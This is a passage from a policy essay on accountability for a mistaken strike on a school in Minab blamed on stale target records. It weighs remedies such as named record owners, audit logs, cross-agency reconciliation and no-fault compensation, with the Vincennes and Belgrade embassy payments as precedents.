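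Whoever left the 20 records stale also contributed, because there would otherwise have been no errors to miss. Better reviewers would not necessarily make up for the stale records. If all three rely on the same old satellite image, they will tend to miss the same buildings, and the calculation that gives 0.16 no longer holds.

### Proposed remedies

A regulation could assign each target record to a named office that owns it and must review it by a set date. This would create the duty that a dereliction charge requires and give analysts a place to send their doubts. But if a single clerk owned 50,000 records, he would be blamed for errors he had little power to prevent. The owner should therefore be an office with enough staff to do the reviews and the power to put a target on hold while it checks the record.

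The software could keep an audit log of the record, the model's output and any warnings as they appeared when each person approved a target. Storage would be cheap compared with an investigation lasting months. A log can show that an officer approved a target after four seconds without opening the image, but it can't show that an officer who kept the image open for ten minutes was looking at it. It would also protect careful officers, who could use it to prove what the screen had not shown them. The main weakness is that the command that carried out the strike may also control the log, and outsiders would then have to trust it to preserve and release evidence against itself. An inspector general could hold a second, classified copy.

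A rule could require agencies to compare their records of the same place and resolve any conflict before a strike. Of the four remedies, this would have dealt most directly with the note that never reached the target database before Minab. Comparison software cannot determine which of two entries is right, and automatic copying could spread an error to every system, so it would be safer to delay the strike until a person decides. If 50 of 1,000 targets had conflicting records and each took an hour to resolve, ten people would need about five hours. That is a modest delay for targets prepared before a war, but a mobile launcher could move in that time, so commanders would want an exception for urgent threats. The rule would need to make them record why they used it.

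States have accepted compensation without fault for damage caused by space objects. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a space object must pay for any damage it causes on the ground, even if no one was careless. The United States has also paid for mistaken attacks without accepting legal liability. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, it paid $4.5 million for the dead and injured and $28 million for the damage to the embassy.

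Those payments followed negotiations between governments, and a family in Minab cannot count on a similar payment. In 2019 Congress authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on voluntary payments to civilians whom US forces harm. Spending the full annual amount on the school alone would provide about $20,000 for each of 150 deaths. The law also limited payments to people whom the military considered friendly to the United States, which could exclude many families in an enemy country.

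A duty to pay without proof of fault would spare families from having to identify a clerk or obtain a classified log. But officials might treat the payment as the end of the matter and leave the database uncorrected. Congress could reduce that risk by charging payments to the budget of the command or agency responsible for the error, though each would then have a financial reason to blame someone else.
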